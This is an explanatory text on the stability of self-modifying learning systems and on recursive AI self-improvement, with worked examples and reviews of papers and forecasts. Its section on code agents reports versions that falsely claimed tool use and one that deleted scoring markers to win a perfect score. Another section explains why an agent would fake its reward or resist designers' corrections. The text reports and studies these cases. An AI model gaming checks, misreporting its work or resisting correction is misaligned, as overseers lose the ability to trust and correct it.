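In the loops described so far, the system changed its weights, but a designer had fixed the rule for changing them. Proofs of boundedness rely on this. For example, the Lyapunov argument for weight decay shows that a weight stays below M/λ, assuming that the push never exceeds M and the leak λ never changes. A system that can lower λ can raise that limit.

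### Levels of self-modification

The single-weight model, w(t+1) = [1 + η(g − λ)]w(t), illustrates the risk when a system can change more than its weights. If a designer chooses η = 0.1, g = 1 and λ = 1.2, the weight shrinks by 2% a step.

| What the system can change | Example | Multiplier per step |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only | none of the settings change | 0.98 |
| Learning rate | η rises to 11 | −1.2 |
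| Learning rate | η becomes −0.1 | 1.02 |
| Learning rule | λ falls to 0.8 | 1.02 |
| Reward | the reward doubles, and so does g | 1.08 |
| Code | the system deletes the leak | 1.10 |

A system with access to its code could also delete a cap, or the program that watches for runaway weights.

The bound can fail even if the leak never disappears. Suppose the push is always 1, and the system gradually weakens its leak so that λ = 1/(1 + t). The leak is always positive, so the limit M/λ is finite at every moment, and a weight that starts at zero stays below it. But the limit keeps rising and the weight grows with it, reaching about 50 at t = 100 and about 500 at t = 1,000.

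Switching between rules can also cause divergence when each rule is stable by itself. Take two weights and two rules:

- Rule A sets the first weight to twice the second, and the second to zero.
- Rule B sets the second weight to twice the first, and the first to zero.

Two learning rules can each bring any pair of weights to zero within two steps when used alone, but make the weights grow without limit when the system alternates between them. In one such case, starting from weights of 1 and 1, the larger weight goes 2, 4, 8, 16 and keeps doubling. Checking each new rule separately would not reveal the problem.

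A bound on the weight norm survives self-modification if it holds for every rule the system can adopt, in whatever order it adopts them. If the learning update, before decay, can never exceed M in size and the decay rate can never fall below some positive minimum, the limit on the norm is M divided by that minimum. Projecting the weights back within a fixed norm also works, provided the system cannot edit the program that does this.

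### Networks that control their own plasticity

Researchers have built networks that control part of their own learning, usually with some limit that the network cannot change. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Backpropamine*, gave each connection a fixed weight w and a changeable part, the trace H. The connection's total weight is w + αH, where α is another fixed number. After each step,

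H ← clip(H + M·xᵢ·xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities of the two neurons and M is an output of the network itself. M acts as a learning rate that the network sets from moment to moment, and it can be negative. Gradient descent trains w and α between episodes, and only the traces change during an episode.

The clip holds each trace between −1 and 1, so a connection's total weight can never exceed |w| + |α| in size. M and the activities also stay between −1 and 1, so without the clip a trace could grow by almost 1 per step and reach almost 200 in an episode of 200 steps. Miconi and colleagues included the clip to counter the instability of Hebbian learning. They had previously used decay or Oja's rule, and found that a hard clip worked at least as well.

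In one test, the network saw pairs of cues and had to report whether each pair included a target cue, which it could identify only from the rewards. Networks that controlled their own plasticity learned the task, while those with ordinary Hebbian traces or no traces failed. Self-controlled plasticity also improved results in a maze with a hidden reward.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, let a weight matrix W rewrite all of itself, including the parts that determine how it changes. For each input, the matrix produces an ordinary output and three instructions: a key k, a query q and a number β. It then updates itself by

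W ← W + σ(β)[Wφ(q) − Wφ(k)]φ(k)ᵀ.

Here φ is softmax, and σ maps β to a learning rate between 0 and 1. The update moves the matrix's output for the key towards its output for the query. Gradient descent sets only the starting weights.

Softmax matters for stability, as Irie and colleagues note, but it does not bound the weights. Suppose φ(k) = (0.75, 0.25), φ(q) is almost (1, 0), and one row of W contains the weights a and b. The bracket for that row is then about 0.25(a − b). The update changes a by three times as much as b, so the gap between them grows by a fraction of about 0.125σ(β) at each step. At σ(β) = 0.8, this is 10% a step, or about 117-fold in 50 steps. If the weights are equal within each row that produces the key, the query or β, those rows never change, so every step uses the same key, query and β, and the gap keeps growing.

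Training can select starting weights that avoid such behaviour on the sequences it covers. On a standard test of learning new image classes from five examples each, the self-modifying matrix scored 61.4%, compared with 62.7% for DeltaNet, in which a fixed network rewrites the weights of another. When the images switched partway through from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-modifying matrix scored 53.3% on the photographs and DeltaNet scored 50.4%. Changing the learning rule during use therefore helped most when the task changed.

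### AutoHebb and its proof

Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, put the control of learning in a separate network. After each answer, the control network receives the main network's internal activity and an outside signal, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It outputs a number m, which scales a Hebbian update:

P ← λP + ηm·h_out·h_inᵀ.

P contains the changeable weights, and h_in and h_out are the activities on either side of them. In this rule, λ is the fraction of P that is kept at each step. Most of the experiments used λ = 1, which means no leak.

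In one task, the networks had to infer the ranking of eight items. They received 20 comparisons between neighbours, such as B and C, and then had to compare items further apart. A version with two control signals got 98.6% right and a version with one got 90.4%. The best rival method, a Hebbian network without a control signal, got 87.8%.

The control network also learned to reduce its own feedback gain. The researchers repeated one comparison 100 times, a kind of repetition the network had never trained on. The value of m fell to nearly zero within about 20 trials, and the network's other answers barely changed.

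Levine and colleagues then simplified a trained network until they could analyse it. The simplified network has one linear layer with output y = w·x. The input x contains two items, each described by d numbers that are either 1 or −1, and the sign of y decides which item ranks higher. Nothing changes after a correct answer. After an error, w becomes w − ηyx, which gives

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² − 2ηy²(1 − ηd).

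If η is between 0 and 1/d, the last term is never positive, so the weight norm never rises. The researchers prove that the weights then converge for any sequence of trials. In their experiments d was 100, so η would have to be below 0.01.

The proof holds only for a linear network with a fixed learning rate, items made up of 1s and −1s, and updates only after errors that an outside signal reports. It also assumes a fixed control rule, whereas the full control network can output m with either sign. If m had the opposite sign after errors, w would become w + ηyx, and y would be multiplied by 1 + 2ηd. With d = 100 and η = 0.005, the wrong output would double each time the same mistake was repeated.

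The network can also converge without learning. An update multiplies the output y by 1 − 2ηd, so if η is below 1/(2d), a wrong output shrinks but keeps its sign, and repeating that comparison alone would never correct it. The proof that the network learns uses exactly η = 1/d, so that each correction flips the sign of y and leaves the norm unchanged. The proof also assumes that some set of weights answers every training comparison correctly, that the starting weights include a little randomness, and that every comparison keeps recurring.

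### A growing context

Ando (2025), in *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data*, proposes a formal model of a system that feeds its outputs back to itself. The model, N2M-RSI ("noise-to-meaning recursive self-improvement"), describes growth in the system's context, not its weights. For a language model, the context is the text it takes as input. The model's main theorem is that the size of the context, ‖C‖, grows without bound once it passes a threshold Γ.

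The theorem assumes that each output m adds to the context:

‖C(t+1)‖ ≥ ‖C(t)‖ + δΩ(m),

where δ is a positive constant and Ω measures how much information the output integrates. It also assumes that Ω exceeds Γ whenever ‖C‖ does. Above the threshold, every step therefore adds at least δΓ, and after k steps the context has grown by at least kδΓ. That is the whole proof. The unbounded growth is already in the assumptions, in the same way that a diary grows without bound if its owner adds at least one page a day and never removes any.

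The theorem does not show that a context will reach the threshold. Its assumptions also do not imply divergence in finite time, because they allow growth of exactly δΓ per step, which is only linear. Ando nevertheless states a finite limit on the time to divergence.

The conclusion does not hold if the context window is finite. Ando proves that if the system discards its oldest text to stay within W units, the context never exceeds W. The context then fills up, loses text and fills up again.

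A larger context also need not mean greater ability. One proposed measure of Ω is how much compression shortens an output. A page that repeats one word compresses very well, so it would score higher than a page of varied and useful text. Ando tested the theory by feeding Llama-3-8B's outputs back to it ten times. With random sampling, the context grew by about 22 tokens a round, to 218. When the model always chose its most likely token, the context levelled off at 9 tokens. The experiment counted tokens and did not measure whether the model improved at anything.

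### A reward with a double exponential

A second framework, EG-MRSI, adds an internal reward and lets the system replace its own learning algorithm. Ando (2025), in *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)*, defines the reward as

f(v) = exp(exp(w·v)) − 1.

The vector v contains the system's confidence, predicted error and expected novelty, each between 0 and 1. The suggested coefficients are w = (1.2, −0.8, 0.6), so confidence and novelty raise the reward and predicted error lowers it. The slope of f drives self-modification.

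| State | w·v | Reward f | Slope of f along w·v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0.5, 1, 0) | −0.2 | 1.27 | 1.86 |
| Highest reward: (1, 0, 1) | 1.8 | 423 | 2,565 |

The slope rises about 1,380-fold, so the incentive to change is strongest when the system is most confident. The external reward has a weight of only 0.1, so it would have to fall by about 4,200 points to cancel the internal gain from the start to the highest-reward state.

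Ando states that the slope stays below a safety threshold if the sizes of the coefficients add up to no more than 3. The suggested values add up to 2.6. But this condition alone doesn't bound the slope, because with any non-zero coefficients, a large enough v makes the slope enormous. Limiting the inputs to between 0 and 1 does bound it, but coefficients that meet the condition could still produce slopes of up to about 10 billion.

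The useful bound comes from clipping, which caps gradients at a threshold. Ando sets this threshold at the median gradient plus three times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread. The formal proof of the bound relies on this clipping, not on the coefficients. If the system recomputed the threshold from recent gradients, the threshold could rise with them. If the system could rewrite the clipping step, the proof would no longer apply.

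Even a fixed clip limits only the gradient at each step. If each update moves a weight by up to K, a thousand updates in the same direction can move it by up to 1,000K. Keeping the weights bounded would also require a leak, a cap or something similar.

The framework's claim that self-modification improves ability has a separate flaw. Ando assumes that ability is a Lipschitz function of the system's state, meaning that a small change in state can cause only a limited change in ability. He then concludes in a lemma that each modification raises ability by at least a certain amount. This doesn't follow, because the assumption limits only the size of the change, so ability could also stay the same or fall.

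### When would an agent change its own reward?

A system that can choose its reward could choose one that is always high. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a related case using an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. They argue that an agent built to maximise its reward signal would use the box, because a faked reward counts as much as an earned one. An agent built to gain knowledge would have little use for it, because observations it produces itself teach it nothing about the world.

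*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the effect of self-modification depends on how an agent evaluates its future, and distinguishes three kinds of agent on that basis. Suppose an agent can do a task worth 6 points, or first install a new reward function that gives 10 points whatever happens. With the new function, it would have no reason to do the task.

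| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the old reward | Install the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by whichever reward function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | by its present function, assuming its behaviour will not change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | by its present function, predicting how its behaviour will change | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change and the realistic agent refuses. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident.

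A realistic agent would refuse a good change to its reward as readily as a bad one. If its designers had made a mistake in the original reward, the agent would evaluate their correction by that mistaken reward and so have a reason to resist it.

The refusal also depends on the agent predicting the consequences correctly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) proved that the guarantee fails for agents that plan imperfectly, whose performance can deteriorate exponentially as they modify themselves.

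In most current learning systems, training reinforces whatever happened to score well, and the system does not choose its reward by planning. After a few chance pairings, for example, Evans's robot could have learned to reward itself for entering empty containers without ever comparing that reward with another.

### Drift across accepted updates

A common safeguard is to test each proposed change and accept it only if the score improves. This does not guarantee progress if the test ends too soon. Suppose a program earns 10 points a day and runs for 100 days before it breaks down, for a total of 1,000. Each proposed update raises its daily earnings by 10% but shortens its life by 20%. A ten-day test would accept the first update because the score rises from 100 to 110, even though the lifetime total falls to 880.

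| Updates accepted | Points per day | Life in days | Ten-day score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 32.8 | 161 | 528 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 10.7 | 259 | 278 |

All ten updates pass the test, and each score is accurate for the period it covers, but the true total falls by 72%. The eleventh update fails the test because the program would break down before the ten days were over. The first update would have failed a 100-day test, since 80 days at 11 points give only 880.

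Random error in the scores can also cause drift. Suppose every proposed update makes the system worse by 0.5 points, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Out of 100 proposals, about 31 will still appear to be improvements. If the system accepts them, it will lose about 15 points, while the measured gains will add up to about 20.

Accepting only updates with a measured gain above 2 points would let through, on average, fewer than one of those 100 harmful updates. It would also reject most useful ones. An update with a true gain of 0.5 points would pass about 7% of the time, compared with 69% when any measured gain is enough.

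### Code agents that exploit their tests

Software agents that rewrite their own code already use this test-and-accept loop. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits the program around a language model, including its tools and how it plans its work, while the model's weights stay fixed. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

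The same method also produced reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Some versions of the agent reported running tools that they had never used. In a separate experiment to reduce these false reports, the researchers based the score on markers that the agent's program wrote into its log whenever it used a tool. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, one version removed them and earned a perfect score because the detector had nothing left to find.

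This version could change the log that the scoring program read, so write-protecting the program would not have prevented the hack. In a safer design, the computer that runs the tools would keep the log where the agent's code cannot edit it.

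## When would self-improvement make ability itself run away?

For ability to run away, each gain has to help produce the next one. Growth in the weights is not enough. In the AI industry this happens mainly through research. AI systems write code, propose experiments and analyse results for the companies that train them. This work goes into a more capable successor, which then helps to build the one after it. The successor may be a new network with its own weights, so the loop can continue even if no single system's weights ever grow.

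Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the work AI has to do before the term applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and says AI has not reached that point. But the feedback could become strong before then, while people still do part of the research.

### The reproduction number

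An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition for AI research. Let x be an AI system's research ability, measured on a logarithmic scale by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Three quantities matter:

- a is the gain, or how much an increase in x could raise the productivity of later research.
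- χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system.
- σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder as x rises.

The reproduction number is

R = χa/σ.

Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. If χa = 3 and σ = 2, a lead of 0.01 makes research about 3% more productive through better AI and about 2% less productive because the easier discoveries are gone. Research therefore goes about 1% faster, and the lead grows. If the benefit arrives without delay, the lead changes at the rate

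dξ/dt = vσ(R − 1)ξ,

where v is the current speed of progress. This is the single-weight model again, with χa as the feedback gain and σ as the leak. Small improvements amplify if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

The share χ depends on more than how autonomous the AI is. It can be high in a laboratory whose staff efficiently check and adopt AI-generated ideas, and low in a fully automated laboratory if most of its results fail their tests.

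### A runaway that ends itself

Research usually gets harder as the best ideas run out. Suppose that current methods cannot take ability beyond x = 1, and that σ = 2/(1 − x), which rises without limit as x approaches 1. If χa stays at 3, then R = 1.5(1 − x). It starts at 1.5 and falls below 1 at x = 1/3. Burtsev's equation, without delay, gives these speeds relative to the start:

| Ability x | R | Speed with feedback | Speed without feedback |
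|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The runaway phase speeds up research by only 21% before progress starts to slow. But the feedback still matters after R falls below 1. At x = 0.8, progress is 11 times as fast as it would be without help from AI.

In Burtsev's own simulations, χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as ability grows, and improvements take half a year to feed back into research. The baseline, which has no feedback, reaches x = 0.5 after 24 years. Burtsev chose this pace to match surveys of when experts expect human-level AI.

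| Gain a | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, but feedback still makes x = 0.8 arrive 22 years earlier. With a gain of 3, R rises to only about 1.06 and drops below 1 again at about x = 0.3. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose values that show different kinds of behaviour and notes that nobody has directly estimated the gain, the hardening of research or the growth of χ.

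The limit at x = 1 applies to one set of research methods. A breakthrough that moved the limit to 2 when x was 1/3 would raise R from 1 to 2.5 in the first example and start a new runaway phase.

### The development cycle as a speed limit

Even when R is above 1, an improvement has to go through a whole development cycle before it can help produce another. If the cycle takes a time τ, the growth rate of a small lead cannot exceed

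(ln R)/τ,

however fast the research itself becomes. For R = 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the limit is about 0.81 a year. Each cycle multiplies the lead by at most 1.5, and two cycles a year multiply it by 2.25.

More research effort brings growth closer to this limit but not past it. When vσ is 1 per year, the lead grows at a rate of about 0.29. A tenfold increase in vσ raises the rate to 0.68, and another raises it only to about 0.80. Shortening the cycle to three months would double the limit.

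Laboratories also learn from one another, so ability can run away across the industry even when it wouldn't at any laboratory alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories produces a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 units at the other. Each laboratory has an R of 0.7 by itself, so its improvements would shrink each round. But if both improve by 1 unit, each improves by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, and the improvements keep growing.

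### Why fast progress does not show that R exceeds 1

Doubling the number of researchers and computers can double the speed of progress, but in Burtsev's model it does not change R, because the feedback speeds up and easy ideas also run out faster.

AI can also make research permanently faster while R stays below 1. Suppose that a laboratory's staff and computing grow by a fixed percentage each year, and that χa and σ stay constant. Without feedback, progress settles at a steady pace at which growing resources just offset growing difficulty. With feedback, Burtsev's equation gives a new steady pace of

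old pace/(1 − R).

An R of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace, and an R of 0.75 quadruples it. At an R of 1 or more, progress keeps accelerating for as long as the conditions last.

A laboratory could also cross the threshold without anyone noticing, because growth just above it can be slow. If R is 1.05, the cycle takes half a year, and vσ is 1 per year, then a lead takes about 21 years to double. To find R, researchers have to measure how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next one, and how quickly research is getting harder.

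### Infinite ability and physical limits

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when ability would reach infinity at a definite moment, the finite-time blow-up described earlier for weights. If ability I always grows at least as fast as cIᵖ, with p above 1, the blow-up happens no later than

T = I₀^(1−p)/[c(p − 1)],

where I₀ is the starting ability. With I₀ = 1 and c = 0.1 a year, this is 10 years for p = 2 and 100 years for p = 1.1. If p is at most 1 and c stays bounded, blow-up cannot happen, though ability can still grow exponentially.

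Physical limits can prevent ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, even if better AI would otherwise accelerate research without end. Jafari and colleagues convert limits on power, cooling, memory and data transfer into a maximum rate of improvement. If ability can never rise by more than M a year, it is at most I₀ + Mt after t years, where I₀ is its starting level. This bound is finite at any given time but grows without limit, and a large M would still allow rapid change.

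The most basic of these limits is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Burtsev expects power supplies, cooling and construction times to impose limits well before such fundamental bounds do.

Jafari and colleagues' blow-up result requires immediate feedback and faster-than-proportional growth at every level of ability. Burtsev's model includes a delay and a limit to what current methods can achieve, but R describes only small changes around the present path. Both models represent ability as a single number.

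Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from benchmark records, but the estimate depends on which level of ability counts as zero. Suppose ability is 10 and grows by 10% of itself a year, so p = 1. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing about the AI, but it raises the estimate of p at that moment to 1.5, which looks like a runaway. Subtracting 5 instead lowers the estimate to 0.5. Their method sets ability to zero on a reference date, so the choice of date can affect the result.

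*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that ability can also grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time. If ability A grows at the rate A·log(A), its logarithm grows exponentially, but A stays finite at every moment. Ord argues that ability can reach infinity in finite time only if the time between generations of AI approaches zero quickly. If generations took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, an infinite number of successors would fit into two years. This would not happen with generations of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by the generation's number), because their sum grows without limit. If training and testing a successor always takes at least a week, ability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large each improvement is.

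### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They multiply three effects:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product of the three effects exceeds 1, progress can keep accelerating even without more people or computers. The paper puts the first effect at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. It estimates the third effect at 6.5, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With those estimates, the product exceeds 1 if the second effect is more than about 0.15, meaning that each additional index point raises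 research productivity by more than about 15%.

The available evidence suggests about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point if the earlier model gave no benefit. The product is then about 0.56, but it depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers that put the productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. Keeping their other figures fixed gives these results:

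| Productivity gain from AI | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, partly because people are only one input to research. But the 9% figure is an average since early 2025, and they believe the effect has been growing. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

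Earlier estimates were equally inconclusive. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether the returns to software research exceed 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. If so, AI researchers running on a fixed number of chips could keep accelerating their own progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated these returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges fell on both sides of 1, and they warned that the underlying data were poor.

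A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken the loop, because even a million AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Extra researchers could make up for scarce computing in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

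The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

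This is good evidence that the feedback exists, but it does not show that R is above 1. If the pace has settled at twice its old level, and AI caused the whole increase, the steady-pace formula gives an R of 0.5. The full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives an R between about 0.1 and 0.7. If the pace is still rising because of AI, R could already be above 1. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

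### The forecasting dispute

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel previously thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but changed this view partly because AI progressed rapidly in fields where answers are easy to check.

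Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the loop is getting stronger. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026, AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

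Sceptics argue that the acceleration may be temporary. Suppose a training process has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new model designs.

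Some algorithmic advances are also useful only with more computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data and from a few changes that help more at larger scales. In that case, past progress would be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

The dispute is partly about which abilities would accelerate. A self-improvement loop could quickly make AI better at programming and mathematics without improving it as much at work where success is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover methods that help it learn other kinds of work.

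Forecasts made before the recent acceleration were more cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. Effective computing power includes gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware, so those forecasts and METR's later estimate of a doubled pace measure different things.

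### Bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement

Nearly all the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed concerned bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. They conclude that collapse, limited computing power and the need for grounding still hold back open-ended self-improvement, in which the standard can change too. Grounding means information from outside the loop, such as test results, that shows whether a change was an improvement. Without it, a system can drift towards its own mistakes, as the language models that trained on their own votes did.

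This does not contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic's development loop includes people, experiments and outside tests, which provide the grounding that a closed loop lacks. Chen and colleagues point out that none of the theoretical limits they review rules out large gains from AI working under human direction.

The sceptical case in the survey also rests on a gap between AI and people in research taste, the ability to choose problems worth solving. That gap may be narrowing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

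A-Evolve-Training is the closest published example of a closed development loop in the survey. The system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human help. It chose changes to the data and training method, tried them and decided which to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of about 4,000.

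During the run, the system's internal test scores reached record highs while its results on the outside test did not improve. The system detected the mismatch and began to count high internal scores against a candidate. It could make this correction only because it had access to an outside result, and people had still chosen the goal and the range of changes it could try. Chen and colleagues caution that the most advanced loops may be inside companies that do not publish them.

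## What can simulations show about these loops, and what can they not?

Researchers can't run a learning system forever to see whether it stays bounded, so they simulate small versions of the loop or train real models for a limited number of steps, and reason from the results.

A simulation can prove that a failure is possible. The example with two states and one weight refutes any claim that learning from one's own predictions is always safe. A simulation can also show that a stabilising term is enough to prevent the failure in a particular model, or that the outcome depends on a certain setting.

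A simulation cannot by itself establish the threshold at which a real system becomes unstable, or how fast the system would then grow. It also cannot show that the system will never run away. If each run had a 26% chance of failing, ten runs would still all stay bounded about one time in twenty. Even 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, and they cover only runs of the same length with the same settings.

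A simulation that doesn't match measurements can still be useful. Simulated brain networks need faster homeostasis to stay stable than biologists have measured, which suggests that the models lack a stabilising process or learn too quickly.

### Step size

Suppose a weight follows the equation dw/dt = −3w, so it decays to zero from any starting value. A simple program approximates this decay in steps of length h. At each step it adds h times the current rate of change, which multiplies the weight by 1 − 3h.

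| Step h | Multiplier per step | Size of the weight after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | about 0.00000002 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | about 0.00001 |
| 0.7 | −1.1 | about 117 |

With steps of 0.7, the weight overshoots zero every time and diverges, although the equation it is supposed to follow is stable.

Large steps can also hide a runaway. Under dw/dt = w², a weight that starts at 1 reaches infinity at time 1. The same kind of program gives a value of about 6 at that time with steps of 0.1, about 30 with steps of 0.01 and about 190 with steps of 0.001. Each result is finite, but the results keep rising as the steps shrink instead of settling on one value, which is a warning sign of a runaway.

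Whether a large step is a mistake depends on what the simulation represents. Neurons change continuously, so in a brain model the runaway at h = 0.7 would be a simulation error. In machine learning, the step is the learning rate, which is part of the system itself, so a network that diverges at a high learning rate really does diverge, though it may be stable at a lower one.

### Runs that end too soon

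A weight that grows by 0.1% a step is only 1.5% larger after 15 steps but about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps.

MEMTIER is a memory system for AI agents that ranks stored notes by a weighted sum of signals, such as how well a note's words match the current question and how old the note is. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in that sum. In *MEMTIER*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) report that the weights "do not diverge" in a run of 15 training episodes.

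The weights stayed bounded because training did not change them. Sidik and Rokach explain that every episode earned almost the same reward. The training method learns from differences between each reward and the average, so the update was zero. The reward was also a poor guide to success, because it depended on a word-overlap estimate of which notes had helped.

In a second run, the system earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. Four passes through 100 questions changed the weights by 0.024 to 0.033. Accuracy on all 500 questions stayed at 38.2%, because the word-matching score has no upper limit and was five to ten times as large as the other signals. This run shows that the weights can move, but it is still far too short to rule out slow growth.

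Longer runs can also miss slow growth. If a weight norm stays within 5% of its starting value for 1,000 steps, any steady compounding growth is at most about 0.005% a step. At that rate, the norm would grow about 10²¹-fold in a million steps.

Whether a method appears to help or harm can depend on the length of the run. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a language model with 7 billion weights on programming problems, using an external reward for programs that passed. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. A study that stopped at step 50 would have reported a threefold improvement. This was a single run, but Lin found the same rise and fall in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes.

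Final scores can also hide a decline during training. Lin trained models in chains of ten 20-step runs. The chains finished at an average accuracy of 20.7% with GRPO and 11.8% with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. GRPO carried more of its gains from one run to the next, but under both methods accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points between the peak of each run and its end.

### Bounds that the program supplies

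MEMTIER also gives each stored note a usefulness score, which rises when the agent uses the note and succeeds. A higher score makes the system more likely to retrieve the note again, which gives the note more chances to earn credit. The program clips every score to between −1 and 1, so no simulation of this feedback loop could diverge, however strong the feedback. A note that receives all the credit for each success reaches the upper limit after ten successes. It would be more informative to count how many notes reach the limit and check whether they crowd out better ones.

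A saturating function, whose output levels off as its input grows, can have the same effect less visibly. For example, a simulated neuron might have one weight, a steady input of 1, Hebbian learning and a leak of 0.1. If its output equals its weight, then dw/dt = w − 0.1w and the weight grows exponentially. If the programmer instead passes the output through tanh, which never exceeds 1, then dw/dt = tanh(w) − 0.1w and the weight settles near 10. Saturation may be realistic, since real neurons have a maximum firing rate, but the simulation shows only that the weight stays bounded with saturation, not that the learning rule would bound it without saturation.

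Programs can also miss divergence if they report it only when a number becomes too large for the computer to represent. The common 32-bit format holds numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A weight that starts at 1 and grows 2% a step passes a million after about 700 steps but reaches that limit only at about step 4,480. A better threshold is one derived from the task, such as the maximum possible value of 100 that van Hasselt and colleagues used for their Atari agents.

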